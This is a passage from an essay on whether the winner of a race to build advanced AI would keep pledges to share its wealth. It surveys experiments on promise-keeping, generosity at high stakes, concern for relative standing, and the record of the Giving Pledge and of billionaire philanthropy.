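| B could send a message but did not promise | 56% | 16% |

Across both versions, 79% of the B's who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised and didn't. Some of this gap may exist because people who already intend to cooperate are more willing to promise to. But the chance to send a message also raised cooperation among B's as a whole, from 34% to 57%, so it must have changed what some of them did. Letting A send the message instead made no significant difference.

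Keeping the promise cost B $4, and about a fifth of those who had promised broke their word. Another team repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out the possibility that the rest had kept their promises to look good in front of the researchers. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. This is some of the best evidence that many people keep a promise when nobody can punish them for breaking it, at least when keeping it costs them $4.

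### Keeping your word or not letting people down

Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing others. Let τ be how likely B thinks A considers it that B will cooperate. Cooperation is worth $10 to A on average, so B disappoints A by 10τ dollars by cheating. If γ measures how strongly B feels guilt, B cooperates when

14 − 10γτ < 10

or in other words when γτ is greater than 0.4. A B who thinks A is 80% confident will cooperate if γ is above 0.5. If A seems only 40% confident, γ has to be above 1. In this model, a promise works by raising A's expectations, which makes B feel worse about cheating.

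The players' guesses fit this explanation. In the $5 version with messages from B, B's who cooperated guessed on average that the A's who trusted them expected 73% of B's to cooperate, while those who cheated guessed 45%. However, someone who had decided to cheat might have found it comforting to believe that A never expected much.

If guilt is the main motive, public cynicism could make a winner less likely to pay, because breaking a promise disappoints no one if no one expected the winner to keep it. The winner could also lower expectations over a few years before stopping the payments.

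In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others. He switched some players to new partners after they had exchanged messages. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so those who had received a promise still expected cooperation. If players only wanted to avoid disappointing people, they should have treated these partners as well as partners they had promised themselves. But players felt more bound by their own promises than by a stranger's. Vanberg concluded that expectations couldn't explain the effect of promises, and that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

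In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how much the recipients of promises could expect, and found that people were more likely to keep their word when the recipient expected more. People therefore seem to keep promises both because they care about their word for its own sake and because they dislike disappointing others. A winner with the first motive might pay even a public that no longer expected it to, but a winner with only the second might not.

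### Larger pots

Larney and colleagues combined 31 comparisons between small and large stakes, with 3,233 participants in total. When the stakes were larger, the share people offered fell by 0.02 standard deviations in the ultimatum game, which is practically nothing, and by 0.14 in the dictator game, which is a small effect. The standard deviation here is a measure of how much offers normally vary from person to person.

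In the dictator game, the share given fell more in experiments where the stakes differed more. Larney and colleagues estimate that making the pot 100 times as large would lower the share by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But the "high" stake in the typical dictator experiment they analysed was only $20, so their estimate is weak evidence of how people would share a fortune.

In an experiment in Bangladesh by Andreas Leibbrandt and colleagues, the pot was either about a day's wages or about 100 days' wages. Dictators gave away a much smaller share of the larger pot (1.1 standard deviations less). Other dictators decided how much to take from money that belonged to the recipient, and they were no greedier with the larger pot. Each comparison involved only 45 people, but *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments and also found that dictators are more generous when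 they take than when they give. A winner might therefore be more likely to honour a pledge if the recipients already owned their share on paper, though a winner that nobody could stop could still take it back.

*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* reports the experiment most like signing a sharing pledge. Participants committed a fraction of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prize was 5, 100 or 1,000 euros. As the prize grew, people committed a smaller fraction but a larger amount. They still committed about 20% of the 1,000-euro prize, which was roughly a month's salary for people their age. The experiment did not test their generosity again after the draw, so it measures willingness to make a pledge rather than to keep one.

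A falling percentage is a bad sign for a pledge to share a percentage, such as the Windfall Clause, but a promise of a fixed sum could still become easier to keep as the stakes grow. On average, people gave up about 200 euros of the largest prize, which would easily cover a promise of 5 euros, the whole of the smallest prize.

Large stakes also affect how recipients behave. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the ultimatum game in northeast India with pots of 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest pot was worth about $410, or around 200 days' wages. As the pot grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it, but recipients became less likely to reject any given share. At the highest stakes, they rejected almost nothing.

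A recipient who turned down a tenth of the pot lost 2 rupees when the pot was smallest and about 20 days' wages when it was largest. So even if the public could still veto the winner's plans, abundance could make that veto harder to use. People might accept a tiny share of an enormous fortune because even that would change their lives.

### Split or steal

Contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls* played for far more money than most researchers can afford to offer. At the end of each episode, two finalists secretly chose whether to split the jackpot or steal it. If both chose to split, each got half. If only one chose to steal, that player got everything, and if both did, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied 287 episodes, with an average jackpot of £13,416. The largest jackpot was £100,150, which one finalist stole from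 the other.

Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split. When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73% did. The rate fell to about 45% for larger jackpots, with no clear further decline above £1,500. About a fifth of the finalists were playing for more than a typical British worker earned in a year. Many people therefore still chose to split when the money could have changed their lives, but slightly more than half did not.

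Finalists could talk before they chose, and about half explicitly promised to split. Those who did were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than similar finalists who made no such promise. Van den Assem and colleagues also cite a study of a Dutch game show by Michèle Belot and colleagues, who found that contestants who volunteered a promise were more likely to cooperate, but those who promised because the host asked them to were not. If the same is true of companies, a pledge made under pressure from a government or the public might be a poor predictor of what they do later.

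Finalists were also about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had voted to remove them earlier in the show, though this estimate is rough because only 28 finalists were in that position. An AI winner might hold a similar grudge against rivals who had tried to stop it, and a pledge to benefit everyone would include those rivals.

A finalist's position differed from an AI winner's in three ways. The other finalist could also steal, so a finalist who stole might end up with nothing. Their friends, colleagues and other viewers would know what they had done. Splitting also cost them half the jackpot, a far larger share than most sharing pledges would require.

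### Ten thousand dollars from a stranger

An AI winner would also be suddenly richer. Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* describes how two anonymous donors offered $2 million in 2020 to give away to people around the world. Each recipient got $10,000 to spend within three months.

In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) followed 200 recipients in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including almost $1,700 in donations to charity.

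That is very generous, but much of the spending that benefited others was not charity and may have gone to family and friends. The recipients had also just benefited from a stranger's generosity, which may have encouraged them to pass it on. They had to spend the money quickly, so they couldn't save it.

How people get their money also affects how much they share. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2020), dictators who had doubled their budget by luck gave away about 37% of it, while those whose budget had stayed the same or fallen by about half gave about 27%. But Larney and colleagues note that people give less when they have earned the money. The head of a company that had spent decades building advanced AI would probably feel the company had earned its winnings, even if luck had played a large part.

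### More power over more people

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, made 162 Swiss business students leaders and gave some more power than others. The leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid. They could keep the default payments, choose a more equal split, or take 50 extra points for themselves, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which reduced the followers' total by 180.

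About 39% of leaders with one follower and no access to the most lucrative option enriched themselves at their follower's expense, compared with about 78% of leaders with three followers and access to that option.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% said that a leader should take extra money at the followers' expense. They then made 168 participants leaders for several rounds and gave some of them more followers and options as the game went on. Among leaders who had not approved of taking extra money, 47% of those with little power never took any in the later rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained more power. Leaders who scored highest on a test of honesty took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

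Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but their experiments did not vary power alone. When the leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, whereas three followers lost only 20 each. Leaders with more options could also gain three times as much by behaving badly. Some leaders may have been responding to the larger temptation, or to the smaller harm to each person, rather than to a feeling of power.

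Both of these would also apply to an AI winner. In the earlier example of a winner that owed $1 trillion a year, breaking the promise would cost each person on Earth about $125 a year. The winner could keep an enormous sum while telling itself that nobody would suffer much. However, a leader might feel more bound by a promise to particular people than by a statement about what a responsible leader should do.

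### Small gifts from large fortunes

In most of these experiments, the amount people could give away grew with the amount they had. The argument from abundance is strongest when the promised sum stays fixed as the payer becomes richer.

Millionaires dividing small sums come closer to this. In *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy studied how people with at least €1 million in the bank divided €100. The millionaires were more generous to people on low incomes when the recipient couldn't refuse the offer (the dictator game) than when the recipient could (the ultimatum game). They also gave more than participants in any earlier study the researchers knew of.

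The millionaires' giving fits the argument from abundance, since €100 was at most a ten-thousandth of what they had in the bank. But Smeets and colleagues couldn't assign wealth at random, so we don't know whether these people gave more because they were rich. They may have been more generous to begin with, or they may have given more because the recipients had low incomes. They also gave away money the researchers had just handed them, rather than their own savings.

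A 2024 experiment, *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts*, varied people's wealth separately from the sum they were dividing. Givers and receivers each had $0.19, $0.75 or $3.00 of their own. In the ultimatum game, when both players were equally wealthy, the giver offered about 45 cents on average, with no significant difference between pairs who had $0.19 each and pairs who had $3.00 each. Wealth did affect offers when one player had more than the other.

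That suggests people were responding to inequality rather than to how easily they could afford the gift. A winner with the same sense of fairness might share readily with people much poorer than itself, but if the whole world became richer, the winner's wealth alone might not make it more generous. The amounts were tiny, though, and the receivers in this game could reject an offer.

*Golden Balls* provides another test. The host always told the finalists how large the jackpot could have been, so Van den Assem and colleagues could compare people who were playing for similar sums but had hoped for different ones. In the early episodes, doubling the largest possible jackpot raised the estimated chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points. A few hundred pounds apparently seemed trivial to someone who had just had a chance of winning £50,000, and the researchers call such sums "big peanuts".

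The finalists were no richer for having missed out on a larger jackpot, so their behavior changed because they saw the money differently. An AI winner might similarly see trillions of dollars as a small sum and give them away without much thought. But the effect disappeared in the second half of the show's run, perhaps because new contestants had watched enough episodes to know the usual size of a jackpot. An AI winner could likewise get used to its fortune and start to care about sums that once seemed too small to matter.

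### One winner instead of an average

In dictator games, the dictator gives away 28% on average, but a single AI winner could be far from the average. More than a third of dictators give nothing, and about a fifth of the people who promised to cooperate in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment broke their word over $4. Those proportions may be very different among people who win a race to build advanced AI. Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random to separate the effect of having power from the character of people who seek it, but a real winner would probably have sought power.

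Laboratory dictators also have very little power outside the game. They can't change its rules, threaten the researchers or take the other participants' savings. When they give money away, the researchers make sure it reaches the recipient. Afterwards, the dictators go back to a world where they need other people's goodwill, which is where their habits of fairness come from. Even if an hour-long experiment hides their choices from everyone, it can't show whether those habits would survive decades in which they needed nobody.

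A sharing pledge might also last far longer than any experiment. B had to keep a promise once, shortly after making it, while a winner that had promised everyone a yearly income would have to decide again every year. But B's promise was a handwritten note to one anonymous stranger with a few dollars at stake, whereas billions of people might know about the winner's pledge and depend on it. That could give the winner a much stronger motive to keep its word than any experiment has created.

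## Surveys and experiments on relative standing

If billions of people depend on a winner's pledge to share, the winner may want their respect, but it may also enjoy being far richer than they are. Sharing could then lower its relative standing a good deal, even if it gave up almost nothing in goods.

### Goods that depend on what others have

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for goods whose worth depends on having more or better than others. Growth can't give everyone the best house in town, even if it gives everyone a warmer one.

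Robert Frank, another economist, has studied such goods since the 1980s. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?* he argues that one person's pursuit of position often imposes large economic costs on others, as well as hurting their feelings. He notes that parents tell children not to compare incomes because somebody will always have more, but an AI winner might be the first person for whom that isn't true.

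To include standing in the winner's decision, we can write its satisfaction as

value = u(W) + s × ln(W/A)

Here u(W) is again the value of its own spending, A is the average wealth of the people it compares itself with, and s is how much standing matters to it. If the winner pays out p in total and each of those people receives g, keeping the promise costs it

[u(W) − u(W − p)] + s × [ln(W/(W − p)) + ln((A + g)/A)]

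The first bracket is the direct cost, and the rest is the loss of standing. The last term, which measures how much richer the others become, doesn't contain W.

### A million dollars for everyone

Suppose the winner owns a million trillion dollars, everyone else owns $100,000 on average, and the winner has promised $1 million to each of 8 billion people. Keeping the promise would cost $8,000 trillion, or 0.8% of the winner's wealth. It would also reduce the winner's wealth from 10 trillion times the average person's to about 900 billion times.

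A winner that cares only about rank has lost nothing, because it is still first by a wide margin. But one that cares about the ratio of its wealth to other people's average has lost something, because that average is now 11 times what it was. If the winner values its own consumption logarithmically, its direct loss is 0.008. With s at only 0.01, its loss of standing is 0.024, three times as much.

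If the winner were 100 times richer, the direct loss from giving the same sum would fall to 0.00008, but the loss of standing would still be 0.024. Abundance therefore doesn't much reduce this winner's total loss from giving even a fixed sum. The loss from giving a fixed share would increase as the winner grew richer. With the larger fortune, giving away 0.8% would provide each person with $100 million, and the loss of standing would rise to 0.069.

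The winner loses less standing by sharing if the recipients are already rich. Giving another $1 million to people who own $10 million each would lower the winner's standing by only about 0.001. The winner would find the promise hardest to keep when the recipients were poorest.

Probably nobody would feel the difference between being 10 trillion times and 900 billion times as rich as a stranger. If the pleasure of being ahead levels off at a ratio of, say, a million, a universal payment would take away almost none of it. Relative standing therefore gives the winner little reason to withhold the payment, unless the winner still cares about the size of the gap when it is already enormous.

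### A co-founder close behind

Winners may compare themselves with only a few people. Suppose one founder of the winning company owns 100 units of wealth and her co-founder owns 95.

| What happens | Her wealth | Co-founder's wealth | Her rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 100 | 95 | First | 1.05 |
| She alone gives 10% to the public | 90 | 95 | Second | 0.95 |
| Both give 10% to the public | 90 | 85.5 | First | 1.05 |
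| She gives her co-founder 2 | 98 | 97 | First | 1.01 |
| She gives her co-founder 3 | 97 | 98 | Second | 0.99 |

The founder loses her place because her co-founder doesn't pay, and the public's gain hardly matters. If both gave the same percentage, her rank and the ratio between their wealth would stay the same. Greater wealth doesn't help her if she alone pays. Even if she started with 100 million units and her co-founder with 95 million, she would still drop to second.

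If two firms had both signed the Windfall Clause, the one with larger profits would always keep more, because the highest rate is 50%. The clause would narrow the ratio between their profits, since the larger firm would pay higher rates. A firm that hadn't signed could overtake one that had.

Whether a promise threatens the winner's standing therefore depends on whether it measures standing by rank or by the ratio of its wealth to other people's. If it cares about rank, it can give the public money, medicine and access to its AI systems without losing standing, provided its peers contribute too. But sharing the capability to build advanced AI could threaten its rank, because a recipient might eventually overtake it. If it cares about ratios, almost any transfer of wealth to people it compares itself with lowers its standing. Sharing control threatens its standing on either measure, because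 the total amount of control is fixed.

### Choosing to be ahead with less

The best-known survey on the subject is *Is More Always Better?* (1998), in which Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices would be the same in both. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than others.

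Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France with mostly similar results. In the largest version, *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather have €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. They could also say they had no preference. About 33% chose to be ahead, and a larger group chose the higher income. The share who chose to be ahead was 25% for leisure time and 16% for debt.

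Respondents who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead on income, which suggests the question measures concern about standing. There was also some evidence that people satisfied with their household income chose this more often. Behringer and colleagues suspect that people short of money took the larger sum because they needed it, so the survey may understate how much people care about relative income once their needs are met. That counts against the argument from abundance, since a winner would have no unmet needs.

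Respondents in these surveys also faced a harder choice than a winner would. They had to give up money to be ahead, whereas a winner that breaks its promise keeps both the money and the lead. But they were choosing between being ahead and being behind, and a winner that gives everyone a million dollars is still ahead. Someone who would give up €1,000 a month to avoid falling behind may not care how far ahead they are. The University of Vermont, describing later research by Solnick, suggests that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses".

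What the winner gives may also matter. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, which collects results from several of these surveys, reports that health and safety were among the least positional things Solnick and Hemenway asked about in 2005. In a Swedish survey, income and cars were highly positional, but leisure and car safety were not. A winner with ordinary feelings might therefore find it easier to give everyone good medicine than a fortune.

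### Neighbours' earnings

People may answer differently when the money is real. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer compared Americans' reported happiness with average earnings in the areas where they lived, each with at least 100,000 inhabitants. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as a similar fall in the person's own income. The link was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours.

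Luttmer found the effect equally strong above and below the median income, but other findings conflict with this. *Last-Place Aversion* (Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues, 2013) describes one study in which people below the median cared more about relative pay, and another with some evidence of the reverse. If comparisons matter mostly to people who fare badly in them, a winner has less to lose from them.

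*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used American data on health and well-being and found that people did better when their immediate neighbours were richer, but worse when people in the wider region were. Rich neighbours may improve local services, or give people reason to expect higher incomes themselves. An AI winner needs neither benefit, though it might still prefer to live among healthy, comfortable people.

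Some evidence suggests that people care more about their income rank than about the ratio of their income to the average. Kuziemko and colleagues cite British research in which a person's percentile in the income distribution predicted life satisfaction better than either their income or its ratio to the average. A study of small Danish neighbourhoods found that income rank predicted economic satisfaction better than income itself. If rank also matters most at the very top, a universal payment would not lower the winner's standing, but neither study included anyone a trillion times richer than their neighbours.

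### Two dollars up or down the ladder

Kuziemko and colleagues tested concern about rank directly. They randomly assigned six players different whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $6 and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then had to give an extra $2, from a separate account, to one of two other players. Players in the middle chose between the person just above them and the person just below, who would overtake them if given the money.

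The 42 players gave the money to the poorer person 75% of the time. Players in the top half of the ranking did so more than 80% of the time, while those in second-to-last place did so less than 60% of the time. Kuziemko and colleagues call this last-place aversion, because a player in second-to-last place who helped the poorer person fell to last place.

An AI winner would be in the position of the first-place player, who had $6 and chose whether to give money to the person with $5 or the person with $4. Giving to the poorer person also better protected first place, so that choice is weak evidence of how leaders behave when generosity threatens their lead. Players in second and third place did have to choose between generosity and rank, and they usually chose generosity. However, they were giving away someone else's money, and the computer reshuffled the ranks in the next round.

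People seem to care more about their rank when it lasts. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, repeated the experiment and found no last-place aversion. When they kept players in the same rank throughout, they did find it, and players in most ranks also disliked changes in the order. Xie, Ho and colleagues, in *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, found that adults in several cultures were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed the order of incomes.

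An AI winner could hold its rank for centuries, so it might defend that rank more fiercely than any of these players did. But an equal payment to everyone would leave the winner and the recipients in the same order. A promise to lift the poorest countries above those in the middle would change the order, so even people who lost no money might resist it.

### Paying to make others poorer

Some people will spend their own money to reduce what others have. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. The players built up money by betting, and two in each group also received arbitrary gifts. The favoured pair then had about £11 each on average, and the others about £6. Finally, all four could anonymously destroy each other's money. Each £1 destroyed cost the player between 2p and 25p and earned them nothing.

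In one experiment, players could pay to destroy other players' money. 62.5% of them did, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Raising the price did not change how many players did this. Players generally destroyed the most money from the richest, and those who had received no gifts were especially likely to destroy money that others had been given.

Players who destroyed richer players' money seem to have acted out of envy or a sense of unfairness, and an outright winner has nobody above it to resent. But rich players destroyed about as much as poor ones. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that favoured players expected the others to attack them and wanted to retaliate. One of them wrote that he knew the others would fry him, "So I fried them first". A winner with nothing to fear from others wouldn't have this motive.

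*Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) reports an experiment in which the computer carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so it didn't matter what anyone else was planning. The results were broadly similar to those without this rule. Across three experiments, 80% of those who destroyed or redistributed money took at least as much from richer players as from poorer ones.

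The experiments therefore show that many people dislike others having more than they do and will pay to change it. They provide much weaker evidence that someone at the top would pay to keep everyone else below them. But breaking a sharing pledge is easier than either, because the winner would keep the money by doing nothing.

### Whom the very rich compare themselves with

Having a lot doesn't seem to satisfy the wish for more. *The more you have, the more you want?* (University of Queensland, 2019) found that people of higher social class had a greater desire for wealth and status than people who had less of both. SPSP's summary of the same research, *The More You Have, the More You Want*, explains that better-off people were more likely to define themselves by what they owned, which drove them to seek more. In later work, Wang, Jetten and Steffens found that greater inequality increased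 the desire for wealth and status in everyone, and a world with an outright AI winner would be more unequal than any in history.

The participants in such studies are well off but not billionaires, and the evidence about the very richest is mostly anecdotal. In 1996 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, complained that America's richest people hoarded their money because they feared slipping down the *Forbes* list of the 400 wealthiest. Time's *The Fine Art of Giving* reported that he called the list "their Super Bowl".

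If Turner was right, they worried about how they compared with one another, not with the public. The example of the two founders would then be a better guide than the example of a million dollars for everyone. Each person on a list of 400 also has a reason to want the others to give first.

Abundance could further narrow the group people compare themselves with. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines the rich moving to a gated world while everyone else lives among people with similar incomes. The average person might never meet anyone much richer or poorer. The rich would then compete only with each other, and what they paid to everyone else would affect their standing only if some of them paid less than others.

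### Being known for giving

Turner proposed ranking the biggest givers instead, and the online magazine *Slate* did so with a list of the 60 largest charitable donations. If generosity earns status, keeping the promise to share could raise the winner's standing, and the desire for status would support the argument from abundance.

The economists Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad argued in 1996 that many people give to charity to show conspicuously how rich they are, according to AcaWiki's summary, *A Signaling Explanation for Charity*. Harbaugh (1998) modelled donors who want both prestige and private satisfaction from their gifts. Charities often publish donors' names in categories, such as everyone who gave between $500 and $999. A donor who wants only the prestige of that category gives exactly $500.

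Harbaugh's companion study of donations by 146 lawyers to their old law school supported the model, as Li and Riyanto report in *Category Reporting in Charitable Giving* (2009). Dean Karlan and Margaret McConnell ran two experiments on public recognition, one with 4,168 previous donors and one with 94 students. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Public Recognition and Fundraising in the United States*, recognition increased donations largely because people wanted to look good, not because they hoped others would follow their example.

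Winning would weaken or remove some of these motives for giving. Glazer and Konrad describe people who give to show that they are rich, but a winner would have no need to, because everyone would already know. People also want a good reputation for benefits such as customers, allies or a spouse. A winner can do without the customers and allies, and has other ways to attract a spouse.

A winner could still enjoy admiration for its own sake. Kuziemko and colleagues cite research suggesting that concern about rank has deep biological roots. When researchers moved a dominant vervet monkey into a group where it was subordinate, its level of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, fell by 40% to 50%. If people respond similarly, a winner may keep wanting admiration long after it has stopped being useful.

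Even then, a winner may be able to gain admiration by giving less than it promised. Harbaugh mentions an earlier model in which donors earn approval according to how far their gifts exceed the average gift. A winner that owned nearly everything could exceed the average with a thousandth of what it had promised. In Harbaugh's own model, it would give just enough to reach the top category. The desire for prestige would make it give the full amount only if people reserved their admiration for winners that kept their word exactly, which is easier when the pledge names a definite sum. A winner could also give nothing and use its AI systems to praise its generosity to the public, or surround itself with flatterers.

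### Land, originals and first place

Some goods will stay scarce however rich the world becomes. Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic works of art to become far more valuable, because nobody can make more of them. He calls them "prestige goods" and doesn't think it would be especially harmful if some people had more than others.

Few sharing pledges directly promise things that stay scarce amid abundance, such as original Vermeers or first place. Income, medicine and access to AI make up nearly all of what people ask a winner to share. But scarcity still matters when recipients spend cash on land.

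If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, each person's share of the land will equal their share of total income. In the economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, where paying everyone $40,000 costs 5% of output, people with no other income could together afford 5% of the Earth's land, or about 980 square metres each, counting deserts and ice. If output then grew another 50-fold and the payments stayed the same, they could afford only 0.1%, or about 20 square metres each.

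The payment has become cheaper for the winner partly because it now buys much less of what is scarce, though it would still buy plenty of anything machines could produce. If the winner didn't want most of the land, it might leave it for others, and land prices would then fall. But if the winner had promised people somewhere to live on Earth, rather than $40,000 to pay for it, growth wouldn't make that promise easier to keep, because the winner would have to give up the same amount of land however rich it became.

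## The record of cheap pledges by the very rich and by rich states

Nobody has ever been as rich as an AI winner would be, but billionaires and wealthy countries have made promises that nobody could force them to keep, and keeping them would hardly change how they live. Some of these promises are now old enough to check.

### A promise to give away half

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its very rich signers publicly promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills (Lutz, 2025). The pledge is not a legal contract, and its administrators don't track how much each signer has given.

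In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised to give away more than 99% of his fortune. He wrote that his family would give up "nothing we need or want" by keeping the promise, and that spending more than 1% on themselves would not make them happier. He contrasted this with people who give to a collection plate and go without films or dinners out as a result. Buffett seems to have had satiable values, at least for his own spending, so even a promise of nearly everything required almost no direct sacrifice from him.

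Hans Peter Schmitz, a professor at North Carolina State University, analysed other signers' public letters and found that many wrote of gratitude to society and family. Some also wrote that they had no better use for the extra wealth, which is close to the argument from abundance.

### What the signers have given

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Giving Pledge at 15* for the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research centre that campaigns against inequality. They tried to work out which signers had given what they pledged, counting each couple or family as one signer. Of the 57 American signers from 2010, 32 were still alive and billionaires. Together, these 32 had given away 17.8% of their wealth. Only one couple among them, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half, with about $4.8 billion given and $2.9 billion left.

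Collins and colleagues calculated these shares as

share given = gifts ÷ (current wealth + gifts)

This measure gives lower scores to people who gave early, because the wealth they kept has had longer to grow. The combined wealth of the 32 grew by 283% between 2010 and 2025, or 166% after inflation. Suppose a signer gave away half of her fortune in 2010 and the other half then grew by 283%. Her score in 2025 would be 21%, even though she had done everything the pledge seemed to require on the day she signed it. But she would also be almost twice as rich as she was before she gave anything away.

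Collins and colleagues think many signers have fallen behind because their assets are growing too fast. Growth of 283% over 15 years is about 9.4% a year, so the signers would have had to give away almost another 9% of their wealth every year to stop getting richer. Buffett's gifts show how even a serious donor can fail to keep up. From 2006 he gave the Gates Foundation 5% of a shrinking block of shares each year. If the shares gain 10% in a year and he then gives away 5% of them, the rest are still worth 4.5% more than the whole block was a year earlier.

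The living signers who hadn't yet given half would have had to give another $367 billion to do so immediately. Collins and colleagues estimate that tax deductions could return as much as $272 billion of that to them. The net cost might be as low as $95 billion, about a tenth of what the 32 owned.

None of these people has broken the pledge, though, because it allows them to wait until death to give. The signers who have died are a better test. Collins and colleagues found that eight of the 22 in the United States had given away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or through their estates. The average share given was 43%. Only Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his whole fortune of $8 billion before he died.

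The number may rise, because some estates are still unsettled. According to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026), the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid out a $3.1 billion bequest seven years after his death. Still, most of the signers who have died had apparently fallen short of their pledges, even though they could no longer use the money. A bequest doesn't reduce the giver's own comfort, but it leaves less for children and other heirs.

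A pledge payable at death would be worth much less from an AI winner. If advanced AI led to treatments that kept people alive for centuries, the winner could keep the whole fortune that long without breaking the pledge.

### Money that leaves the fortune and stays in the family

Most of the signers' gifts went to organisations they or their relatives controlled. Collins and colleagues estimate that the 2010 signers had given $206 billion to charity, including $164 billion to private foundations. In 2023 the living signers' foundations held about $120 billion.

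Steve Case, the founder of America Online, and his wife Jean have given about $142 million, almost all of it to their own foundation. Over the three most recent years on record, the foundation made only one grant, of $10,000. Over five years it paid its trustees more than $717,000. The Cases prefer investments that they expect to do some good and earn a return, and Jean Case has argued that this lets donors monitor the results more closely.

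American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September that the largest ones were only just exceeding this minimum. Their founders have already given the money away and can't legally take it back. Paying it out faster wouldn't make their own lives less comfortable, so something else must be holding them back, such as a wish for the foundation to last or to keep deciding who benefits. The foundations of the living 2010 signers paid out more than the minimum, with a median of 9.2%.

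An AI winner could similarly keep control of income it had given up on paper. It could transfer a trillion dollars to a fund for humanity, appoint the fund's directors, and release the money slowly to people it approved of.

### Buffett and the Gates Foundation

In 2006, Buffett made a separate pledge, which he called "irrevocable", to give shares to the Gates Foundation every year. One of its conditions was that Bill Gates or Melinda French Gates remain alive and active in the foundation. Over nearly two decades he gave the foundation about $48 billion.

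In June 2026 Buffett paused his gifts to the Gates Foundation. Lake (2026), in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he wanted to see the results of a review of the foundation's ties to the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Two weeks later Buffett announced that the foundation would get nothing that year and that his remaining shares, worth about $140 billion, would go to four foundations connected with his family by the end of 2034. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*, traces the rift to the Gateses' divorce in 2021. Buffett had already said in 2024 that the foundation would receive nothing from his estate.

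Whether he broke the 2006 promise depends on how one reads its conditions. Either way, he still intended to give all the money away, so he didn't stop these gifts to keep it for himself. The gifts cost him no more in 2026 than in 2006, but he no longer wanted this recipient to have them. A giver has little selfish reason to break a promise that costs him little, but he may still break it if he falls out with the people he promised to help.

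Fowler (2026) reports in *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* that Buffett died on 1 December 2026, aged 96, and was more than twice as rich as when he signed the Giving Pledge. His larger promise, to give away 99% of his wealth, is therefore due. Fowler adds that Buffett's three children run the four foundations and have until the end of 2034 to distribute the money. If they do, he will have kept his pledge, and the money will have gone to people he never named.

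### Signers who changed their minds

The investor Peter Thiel has been urging people to withdraw from the Giving Pledge. Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, reports Thiel's claim that most of the signers he has spoken to expressed regret. More than a hundred people signed in the first five years, but four signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Taryn Jensen, the Giving Pledge's interim leader, replied that many signers had already met their commitments. Since the organisation doesn't track gifts, outsiders can't easily check this.

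Thiel objects to who gets the money. When he tried to talk Elon Musk out of his pledge, he warned that the fortune would go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates, according to Fortune (2025). Thiel estimated that the pledge was worth $1.4 billion to Gates, based on Musk's chance of dying in the coming year. Musk asked whether he was supposed to give the money to his children instead. The pledge doesn't require anyone to give to Gates or to causes he likes, so Musk could have kept it and chosen other charities.

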